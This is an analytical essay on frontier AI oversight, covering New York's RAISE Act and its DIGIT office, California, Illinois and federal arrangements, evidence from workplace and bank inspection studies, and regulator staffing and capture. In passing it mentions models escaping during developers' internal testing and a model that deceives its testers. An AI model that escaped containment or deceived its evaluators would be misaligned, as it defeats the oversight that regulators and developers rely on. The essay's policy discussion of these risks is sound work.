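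The state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. It has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and more than 80 scientists will contribute. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the scientists can study only what companies disclose publicly. They could find weaknesses in a model already on sale but could not examine an unreleased one. The 2026 breakouts all happened during developers' own testing.

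### The Attorney General's role

DIGIT can fine developers only for violations involving the disclosure statement or unpaid fees. The fine is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The Attorney General enforces everything else and can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes misleading statements, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, far less than the EU can impose.

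Penalising developers for breaking their own frameworks makes the frameworks enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer can loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

On 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit to lead this work. The unit will also work on data privacy, online scams and chatbots, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that James was still recruiting lawyers for it in late November.

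James can get information that DIGIT cannot. State attorneys general can subpoena documents and compel testimony before suing, according to Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2*. Her office also runs a confidential portal for people who work at AI companies, which is especially useful when the official reports come from the companies.

DIGIT will follow developers from quarter to quarter but cannot compel them to produce documents. The Attorney General can, but her lawyers will usually need a reason to investigate. DIGIT has to consider passing its reports to her, though it may have only a company's own summary to show her. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to escalate problems even within the Federal Reserve, and escalation may be harder between New York's two separate agencies.

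### Ten million dollars and one new hire

DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026, just over three months before the Act takes effect. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company, became deputy director. A lawyer is a reasonable first choice for an office that will mostly receive filings. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that staff of the financial regulator were already helping and that more full-time staff would follow.

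The Ukrainian site Finance.ua reports a state budget of $10.4 million for the Act, covering computer systems and staff, and says officials had not announced the office's final size. If half of the money paid for staff at $200,000 each, DIGIT could afford about 26 people. That would be enough to read every filing closely, but too few to test models from several developers, even if the law allowed testing.

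Large developers will pay the office's costs in proportional shares. Ten developers sharing $10.4 million would pay an average of about $1 million each, so the state could afford a much bigger office without much burden on taxpayers or the industry.

DIGIT may not spend all its time on catastrophic risks. When Hochul proposed it in January 2026, she also wanted it to coordinate policy on social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). Harm to children from chatbots will probably get more attention than a quarterly risk summary, as consumer scandals did at the FSA. A deputy director responsible for the RAISE Act should help keep some attention on catastrophic risks.

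A bill that two New York lawmakers introduced in late October 2026 would give the office much more power. State-licensed examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The bill would cover any frontier developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, even one with no product yet. Developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated. DIGIT could limit the computing power developers use for training and automated research, and the Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

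The examiners would fill the most important gap. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers so that companies cannot "run circles around them". Limiting computing power is a more severe measure, and DIGIT would need its own experts to judge when to use it.

### California, Illinois and the White House accord

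| Arrangement | Main check on developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks, and incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same frameworks, quarterly summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors, both voluntary | Companies to have them by 31 December 2026 |

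California's law is the lightest of the three state laws. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but developers send incident reports to the governor's Office of Emergency Services instead of a specialist AI office. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger.

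*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach as a way to collect evidence. Acting too early could lock in bad rules, and waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. The law therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and relies on government to verify it. This is sensible for a regulator that does not yet know what to require, but so far California relies much more on trust than on verification. Singer and colleagues themselves want the state to build up independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

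Illinois goes furthest towards verification. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which The Paypers calls safety compliance audits. If the auditors check only whether a developer followed its framework, they could pass a developer whose framework is weak. An annual audit will also miss many models unless the auditors look at how the developer handled each release during the year.

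The White House accord calls for auditors sooner but has no legal force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It sets out four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

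On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies will form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and will have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. The companies will therefore hire auditors before they have the standards those auditors are supposed to check. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different examinations.

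The auditors report to the company's own board. Boeing also paid the people who checked its aircraft, but the FAA could take work back from them. Under the accord, an auditor who finds a serious problem has no regulator to report it to, though a good auditor could still help a board that wants to know about such problems.

### An industry-funded body like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that oversees US brokers. The industry pays for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but would become a condition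 of releasing a model in the US once the process had proved effective. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy consider the model reasonable but think its details could ruin it. Their first concern is independence. Before 2008, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and this conflict of interest damaged public trust. FINRA tries to prevent such conflicts by having more public than industry governors on its board, but public governors can acquire conflicts over time too.

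They recommend splitting the funding, so that money from outside the industry pays for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers pay for shared testing tools. This would protect the standards, but the people who carry out the tests would still need funding. New York's fees are one possible model. Developers have to pay them and the state decides how to spend them, so a company cannot threaten to withdraw its money after a bad result.

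Secrecy is a harder problem. FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, but tests of frontier models will. A body with early access to every leading developer's models would be a prime target for spies. If intelligence agencies took control to protect the findings, the body could become an extension of those agencies without their usual safeguards. If the body avoided sensitive subjects, an adversary might discover a dangerous capability first. A government regulator would face the same dilemma, so this is mainly a reason to have strong security and clear classification rules, whoever runs the tests.

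Another problem is that companies currently choose whether to give evaluators access, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Hassabis's plan would eventually fix this by making tests compulsory, but it needs a date for the change and someone other than the developers to decide when the testing process has been shown to work. Even compulsory tests in the last 30 days before release would come too late for some dangers, such as a model escaping during earlier internal testing.

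Nguyen and colleagues also warn that there is no settled science of measuring what frontier models can do. Models outgrow the tests, evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can become outdated when the system changes. They see these as problems to design around rather than reasons to wait. They are right not to wait, since evaluators will learn partly by testing real models. But poor measurement does the most damage when a model is evaluated only once, before release, whereas a supervisor who keeps watching after release can correct an early mistake.

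The industry-funded body was still a proposal in early December 2026. An order in June had set up voluntary government scrutiny of models before release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) concludes that the White House apparently went in the other direction with the September accord. Under the accord, companies will meet regularly to set standards, as in the FINRA idea, but it does not include the public agency that would supervise them. A federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. Trump has also said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety.

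### Federal bills that would override the states

Congress could remove much of DIGIT's work before the office has gained any experience. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A July proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would displace the New York, California and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one frontier developer's suggestion to write the state laws into federal law and then override them, and to strengthen the federal centre that tests models.

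The White House says a patchwork of conflicting state laws would hold back American innovation. The laws differ on deadlines and audits, but developers can use the same framework in New York and California. New York's Act also lets DIGIT accept incident reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal standard, if the office gets a copy.

One national regulator with real powers would be better than several state offices without them. But the post *Congress moves at tech pace* identifies a serious flaw in the FRONTIER Act. Nothing in the bill makes its override of state laws depend on the new federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, the state laws would still be overridden and developers would be subject to neither.

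## What studies have measured about more and less inspection

Nobody knows how much harm an extra hour of supervision would prevent at an AI developer. Economists have come closer to measuring this for factories, other workplaces and banks, because there are thousands of them and their injuries, pollution and bad loans are common enough to count. Most of their studies found that closer supervision reduced harm, and few found much damage to the companies. But the benefit depended heavily on where supervisors looked and whether they acted on what they found.

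### Why simple comparisons mislead

Regulators tend to inspect companies where they expect trouble, so comparing companies they inspect often with companies they rarely visit gives the wrong answer about the effect of inspection. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, told a US House subcommittee that many workplace inspections follow an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces therefore often have more injuries than others, even if the inspections do some good.

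Comparing the same company before and after an inspection can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a factory normally has about 10 injuries a year, and one year it has 15 through bad luck. If inspectors visit because of the 15, injuries will probably fall back towards 10 whatever the inspectors do, and the visit will seem to have cut injuries by a third. The same problem affects research on banks. Liberty Street Economics describes a study that found that banks became less risky after public enforcement orders. The orders may well have worked, but some of those banks might have become safer anyway.

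Inspection also changes what companies record. Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, often find gaps in a company's injury log and make the company keep better records, so recorded injuries can rise while real injuries fall. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records. Afterward, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled, according to Levine.

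To avoid these problems, researchers look for companies that received more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to how safe they were, such as a lottery or an office move.

### Random inspections of dangerous workplaces

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In *Science*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. They counted injuries using workers' compensation claims, because an inspection gives companies no new reason to change how they record claims. The inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the effect seemed to last at least five years.

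A U.S. Department of Labor review rated the study's evidence "moderate" because the researchers did not know which firms were in the lottery and lost. They had to build their own comparison group, which may have included firms that the lottery picked but inspectors never visited. However, injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, so the comparison is probably sound.

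The same researchers then studied a larger federal lottery, covering 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. These were among the most dangerous in the country, with injury rates two to four times the average. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, choosing workplaces for inspection reduced their serious injuries by 3% over the year they were chosen and the next three. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 7% of the time.

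The team's later article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. The earlier 3% figure probably understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the workplaces it chose, and within a few years it inspected 24% of those it had not chosen. But the researchers had committed to the analysis behind the 3% figure in advance, so they could not have picked it for its result. Inspections probably reduce injuries by somewhere between a few percent and 9%.

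Even a small effect can justify an OSHA inspection, because each one cost the agency only about $3,400. Arnold Ventures estimates that each inspection prevented 0.8 serious injuries, which works out at about $4,250 per injury prevented. This figure excludes what employers spent on making their workplaces safer.

### Where inspectors go, and what they do next

Extra inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen half of 960 industrial plants. According to the study's supplement, about 60% of pollution readings met the legal limits without the extra visits, and the visits raised this by roughly 2.5 percentage points, a difference barely distinguishable from chance.

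The researchers blame poor targeting. When officials chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on those they thought were dirtiest. Half of all plants received less than one visit a year, while the dirtiest might receive ten. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits. In the researchers' simulations, visits that officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though the officials had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

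This is good evidence for letting inspectors use their judgement, but the threefold figure comes from a model of how plants and officials behave, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct result that the extra visits did little.

Weak follow-up is probably another reason. The regression results in the supplement imply that even when a plant's latest reading was more than five times the limit, the regulator left the plant alone about 70% of the time. A plant has little reason to buy a filter if nothing happens when an inspector finds a violation that serious. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors similarly found many weaknesses but were slow to escalate them. The researchers also sent some plants a letter reminding them of the limits, and it had no significant effect on pollution.

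Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if it had used machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. It would have done nearly as well by inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries. The difference between the two approaches therefore seems to be small for workplace injuries, although Black and Baldwin warned with their example of Millco and Scatterco that the riskiest company may not be the one where a regulator's effort achieves the most. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Johnson and colleagues urge OSHA to adopt these methods. The methods need records of thousands of past injuries, so an AI regulator could not use them to predict catastrophes.

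### When bank supervisors resigned

In 1983 the US government moved one of its regional Federal Home Loan Banks from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. The bank supervised thrifts (savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans) in five states from New Mexico to Mississippi. The move was hasty and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. That left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts.

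Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used this move as a natural experiment. The official reason for it, that Dallas was easier to reach, had nothing to do with the condition of the thrifts, and the rules for federally chartered thrifts remained the same as elsewhere. The researchers measured the share of assets these thrifts put into riskier property investments, such as loans to developers, before and after the move.

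After adjusting for differences in local economies and the thrifts' finances, the researchers found that thrifts in the district raised this share by about 3.5 percentage points more, on average, than thrifts elsewhere in the country. By the end of 1985 the difference was more than 7 points. Thrifts had capital of only about 3.5% of their assets, so even modest losses on the extra loans could bankrupt many of them. At the start of 1986 the other districts agreed to lend 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations, and the extra risk-taking stopped.

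The thrifts in the district also became more likely to fail. Their failures cost the government's insurance fund more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent thrifts (Kandrac and Schlusche 2021).

The study is unusually convincing about cause and effect because three findings count against the obvious alternative explanation, the Texas oil and property boom. Thrifts in Arkansas also took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, and neither state depended much on oil. Leaving out Texas hardly changed the result. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such increase in risk.

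However, the study measured what happened when thrifts lost nearly all supervision just after Congress had allowed them to make new kinds of loans. It is strong evidence against having almost no supervisors, but it doesn't show whether 12 supervisors per company would do better than eight.

### Ordinary differences in attention

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) compares banks of similar size that receive different amounts of supervision. Each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts supervises its own banks and gives the most attention to its largest, so the third-largest bank in one district may get more attention than a bank of the same size that ranks tenth in another. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a bank in its district's top five receives 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than a bank of similar size outside the top five.

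The researchers matched banks on size, complexity and types of business. Banks among the largest in their district had steadier earnings than their matches, and their rates of non-performing loans, which borrowers had stopped repaying on time, were 15% to 25% lower. The researchers estimate that a 20% increase in supervisory hours went with a 9% to 10% fall in earnings volatility, a reduction in risk about equal to that from an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The difference in risk was greater during downturns, when bank failures do the most damage.

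The results depend on the matching. A bank that dominates its district may face less competition, which could make it safer regardless of its supervisors, and the researchers could not completely rule this out. They also work for the New York Fed, which supervises banks. Still, most regulators are deciding whether to add or remove some hours of supervision, and this study is closer to that choice than the thrift study is.

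### Strict and lenient examiners

The number of hours doesn't show how strict supervisors are. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) measured strictness using a rota under which state and federal examiners take turns at the same banks. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, and examiners visited every 12 or 18 months.

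"Inconsistent Regulators: Evidence from Banking" compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same US banks when they took turns inspecting them on a fixed rota. Federal examiners were almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. The rota did not depend on the bank's condition, so the difference was not due to federal examiners arriving at worse times. The gap was largest in the rating for management, where examiners probably had the most discretion. An AI regulator will have to make many judgements of this kind, so two officials could easily reach different conclusions about the same developer.

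State bank examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of working for them later. Even a regulator that isn't corrupt can therefore be too lenient if its officials worry about local jobs or lack the resources to challenge a company.

After federal examinations, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits. This is more likely because examiners made them report losses they already had than because strict supervision damaged them. The result can be consistent with the lower rate of bad loans that Hirtle and colleagues found, since strict supervision could reveal bad loans at first and discourage them later.

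Agarwal and colleagues also found more bank failures in states with more lenient examiners. This is weaker evidence than that on ratings, because a bad local economy could cause both the leniency and the failures. They found, more convincingly, that banks were more likely to fail later if their state examiners had been much more lenient than their federal ones.

Until the 1990s, state and federal examiners both oversaw these banks in every period. They then began taking turns, which saved the banks paperwork but made supervision more lenient overall. If US states and a federal agency share oversight of AI developers, the stricter regulator could lose influence in the same way.

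### What closer supervision cost companies

In California, Levine and his co-authors looked for harm to the inspected firms and did not find any:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The results for employment and payroll rule out large losses, but the sales data are compatible with a fall of 8%. In Gujarat, 12.3% of the plants with extra inspections had closed by the end of the experiment, compared with 13.5% of the others, so the extra inspections did not seem to drive plants out of business.

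Averages can hide harm to particular companies, though. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compared US plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. Plants with fines below $100 per worker employed about 5% more people afterwards and were half as likely to close. Plants with higher fines employed about 1% fewer people and were 70% more likely to close.

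Watson's explanation is that only some safety measures pay for themselves. Employers can protect workers from lead mainly by washing contaminated clothing, but protecting them from the solvent methylene chloride requires expensive air filters and monitoring. The average fine is $12 per worker for lead violations and $6,500 for methylene chloride. Plants with high fines also had to pay new staff 4.4% more, which Watson attributes to damaged reputations.

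OSHA did not assign fines at random, so badly run plants may have been more likely both to receive a high fine and to close. The 70% increase in closures is also small in absolute terms. Watson's figures imply that about 1% of comparable plants would have closed anyway, so the increase would mean roughly seven more closures per thousand heavily fined plants.

The evidence on bank lending is mixed. Hirtle and colleagues found no significant slowdown in lending at banks that received more attention from supervisors, but they note that most earlier studies linked tougher supervisory standards to slower loan growth or stricter conditions for borrowers. In *The Death of a Regulator* (2017), Granja and Leuz found that small-business lending by the affected banks rose by roughly 10% after stricter supervisors took over from the Office of Thrift Supervision. Strict supervision can force a bank to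 recognise losses and lend less, but it can also make the bank better at managing its loans.

These studies measured jobs, sales and lending, not the number or quality of new products. None of them involved an interruption as severe as Japan's reactor shutdown. They are therefore a poor guide to what people would lose if a useful AI model were delayed.

### What carries over to AI

The thrift study is probably the most relevant to AI. The thrifts had recently entered businesses they did not understand well. Within about two years of losing their supervisors, they had taken on enough extra risk to threaten their survival. AI developers can change what they do much faster than a thrift can build up a loan portfolio. A new AI regulator should therefore worry about long gaps in supervision, such as when several experienced people leave at once.

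The estimates of how much harm inspection prevents apply to AI much less well, because the harms that most concern an AI safety regulator are rare or have never happened. Suppose there are ten developers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and close supervision would halve that chance. If a regulator closely supervised only five of them, it could expect one catastrophe about every 40 years in that group and one about every 20 years among the other five. It would take many decades and multiple catastrophes for the regulator to learn that its supervision worked. The California researchers could detect a 9% reduction in injuries because they had data on hundreds of firms and injuries were common.

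The finding that inspections did little damage to companies may not apply to AI developers either. A factory that prevents an injury saves on compensation and lost working time, so some safety measures pay for themselves. A developer that prevents a catastrophe also avoids some losses, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Expensive safeguards against catastrophe are more like protection from methylene chloride than from lead, and a regulator should expect developers to resist them more.

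Large bank failures are also rare, so Hirtle and colleagues measured bad loans and volatile earnings instead. An AI regulator could similarly track security breaches, safeguards that fail official tests, and the time a developer takes to fix a problem. But economists have long records connecting bad loans to bank failures, while nobody has shown that fewer small AI incidents mean a lower chance of catastrophe. A developer could become very good at preventing routine breaches and still train a model that deceives its testers.

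If an AI regulator supervises developers more closely, it will probably hear about more incidents, just as OSHA's fines led factories to record more injuries. It should not treat that rise as proof that supervision is failing, or a later fall as proof that models are safer. Tests that officials run themselves, the same way each time, would be better evidence because they would depend less on what developers choose to report.

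The Gujarat experiment also suggests how an AI regulator could use the random checks that the Hampton Review recommended. The regulator could test a few safeguards chosen at random, and compare how often it finds serious defects in those with how often it finds them where it expected problems. If it found them just as often in the random tests, it would know that it was not yet good at deciding where to look.

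## Staffing, expertise and independence from industry

Most people who know how to test frontier models work for AI developers or could easily get a job with one. A regulator that wants to do its own testing therefore has to recruit from the industry it supervises, usually at lower pay, and still be willing to overrule it.

### Which skills to hire and which to borrow

The regulator needs people who can test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Such testing has become harder as models take on long tasks without human prompting. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was correct, but the agent may have made a huge mistake along the way, so evaluators have to look at every step it took.

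Security specialists can judge whether outsiders could steal a model and whether a test environment would contain one. Risk management auditors check whether a company acts on its own test results. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, failed its own liquidity tests for months before it collapsed. Lawyers make sure that the regulator's orders and demands for information would survive in court.

Examining a company is the skill that AI researchers are most likely to lack. Examiners have to notice when two managers give different answers, write findings that the company cannot misread, and decide when to stop accepting promises. Bank and nuclear regulators have done this for decades, so a new AI regulator should hire some of their examiners, even if they know little about AI at first.

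A regulator can borrow people with narrow skills, such as a virologist to help design a test or a barrister for one case, but it should employ the people who choose the tests and decide whether the results are good enough. Otherwise its staff can lose the ability to judge the work they delegate, as the FAA's engineers gradually did after delegating work to Boeing.

### Two expert bodies without powers

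Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test frontier models for their governments, but neither can compel a developer to do anything. The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match President Trump's preferred term for AI.

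| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan |
| Staff | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | Less than a third as many |
| Pay | £100,000 to £162,500 for the director | Ordinary federal scale stops just under $200,000 |
| Access to models | Voluntary, and interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Reports on models | Still publishing | Stopped in June 2026 |

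The UK staffing and pay figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026. DSIT (2026), the annual report of the institute's parent department, confirms the number of technical staff and adds that they have tested more than 30 models. The budget figure is from Mint. The Associated Press puts the institute's budget at about eight times the US centre's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. The estimates differ only because the Associated Press counts just the money Congress provides each year, while Transformer adds half of a two-year loan. The gap will probably widen, since The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the institute will get another £120 million.

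The institute's work has had visible results. The companies' own safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the institute had found and none from the US centre, according to Transformer. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, cited a letter from the institute when he told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute had found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, and he also announced a cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

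But this kind of influence depends on who is in office and on companies' goodwill. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute early access. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The institute regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Britain's AI minister was confident that the institute could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

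A legal right to test models would have only partly helped the institute. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so American companies would have had to choose between a British law and a request from the White House. They might have released the models in Britain later, or not at all.

### Political intervention at the US centre

The US centre has had more trouble with its own government than with developers. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of the company was part of the reason for his removal. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of the parent institute became acting head (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

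In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a web page describing the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The White House then planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to work under two White House officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

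The case for the move is reasonable. A White House official blamed it on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some people outside government think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Decision-makers might also hear about a dangerous model sooner. But the centre no longer publishes its findings, so nobody outside government can check whether officials have softened or ignored them.

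A law could protect the centre better than its current position does. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would give it a statutory basis (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill would also raise its funding to $20 million. To protect the centre's independence, Congress would also need to limit the grounds for dismissing its head and give the centre a right to publish.

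Britain's institute is less independent than its record suggests. It belongs to a department that lists growth as its first aim and is investing in British AI companies. Japan's old nuclear regulator was similarly part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power. The institute has been blunt with the Prime Minister, which shows that it can still speak freely, but no law guarantees this.

### Expertise without authority, and authority without expertise

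An expert body without authority can find a danger but has to leave the response to others. Companies can also stop sharing their models with it, which gives it a reason to go easy on them in public. A body with authority but little expertise may miss the danger, as the FAA did when it failed to understand the flight-control software on the 737 MAX. It may also delay something safe because it cannot tell that it is safe, which may be one reason Japan's regulator took so long to clear the Tomari 3 reactor.

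Both problems appeared in the US government's handling of Mythos and Fable in 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the two models. The centre seems to have tested one of them days before Anthropic had to take it offline, but Transformer reports that the centre's evaluations had little influence. The decision came out of a contest between White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders. The controls may have been justified, but the officials who imposed them relied little on people who understood the models.

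A parliament can grant powers in a single vote, while a good technical team takes years to build. This is a reason to start hiring before the powers take effect, but not to delay them until the team is complete. The UK institute has shown that even a very good team can suddenly lose access to models if it lacks such powers.

### How to get the expertise

**Faster hiring.** In 2024 the institute told Britain's civil service regulator, the Civil Service Commission, that the specialists it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The commission let the institute skip the usual open competition for certain roles, according to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In return, the institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report on whom it hired. The arrangement worked well enough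 for the commission to extend it to other organisations. But these appointments are for a fixed period, so people may leave just as they have come to know a developer well.

**Higher pay.** Many of the institute's staff took a pay cut to join. Wills suggests that governments can make up for lower salaries by offering the chance to serve the public and the authority to make decisions. The evidence for this is mixed, because the EU AI Office has struggled to recruit even though it can offer much more authority than the institute. A special pay scale would help, but other officials may resent it and developers can usually pay more.

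**Fees on developers.** Suppose a regulator paid 50 specialists $500,000 each and divided the $25 million total equally among ten developers. Each developer would owe $2.5 million, or 0.5% of revenue for the smallest company covered by most of New York's rules. The industry can afford this. But the regulator would then depend on each developer for a tenth of the money, and it could hesitate to take a step that might drive one away. Legislators can reduce this risk by fixing the budget first and dividing it among whichever developers remain.

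Seconding staff from developers brings in current knowledge quickly. Japan's nuclear regulator bars secondees from matters involving their own employers. In AI, that rule would create another problem, because secondees would examine their employers' direct rivals and later return to their employers with what they had learned.

**Contractors.** A regulator can hire outside evaluators for busy periods, but much of what they learn leaves with them. The most experienced firms also tend to have worked for developers, so a regulator that excludes every firm that has done so may have few good ones left.

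**Shared evaluators.** Several national institutes already use Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running tests, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. A small regulator could save years of work by using both. But if every regulator runs the same tests, they will all miss the same dangers, and developers will learn what to prepare for. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to support Britain's private AI testing industry and help its firms become trusted providers. That could produce more evaluators, but promoting these firms would make it harder for the institute to criticise their work.

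**AI tools.** Supervisors can use AI to read filings, compare them with earlier ones and run tests. DSIT reports that a tool for analysing replies to three public consultations matched human accuracy and saved 2,418 staff hours. A small regulator could save even more. But the best models come from the companies it supervises, so the regulator would need to keep one developer's secrets out of another's model, and have people or an unrelated model check any conclusion about the developer that supplied the tool.

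### Two kinds of capture

Regulatory capture can be material or cultural. In material capture, an official goes easy on a company hoping to gain something, usually a better-paid job. In cultural capture, an official who has spent years with a company's staff comes to see problems as they do, and may not notice the change.

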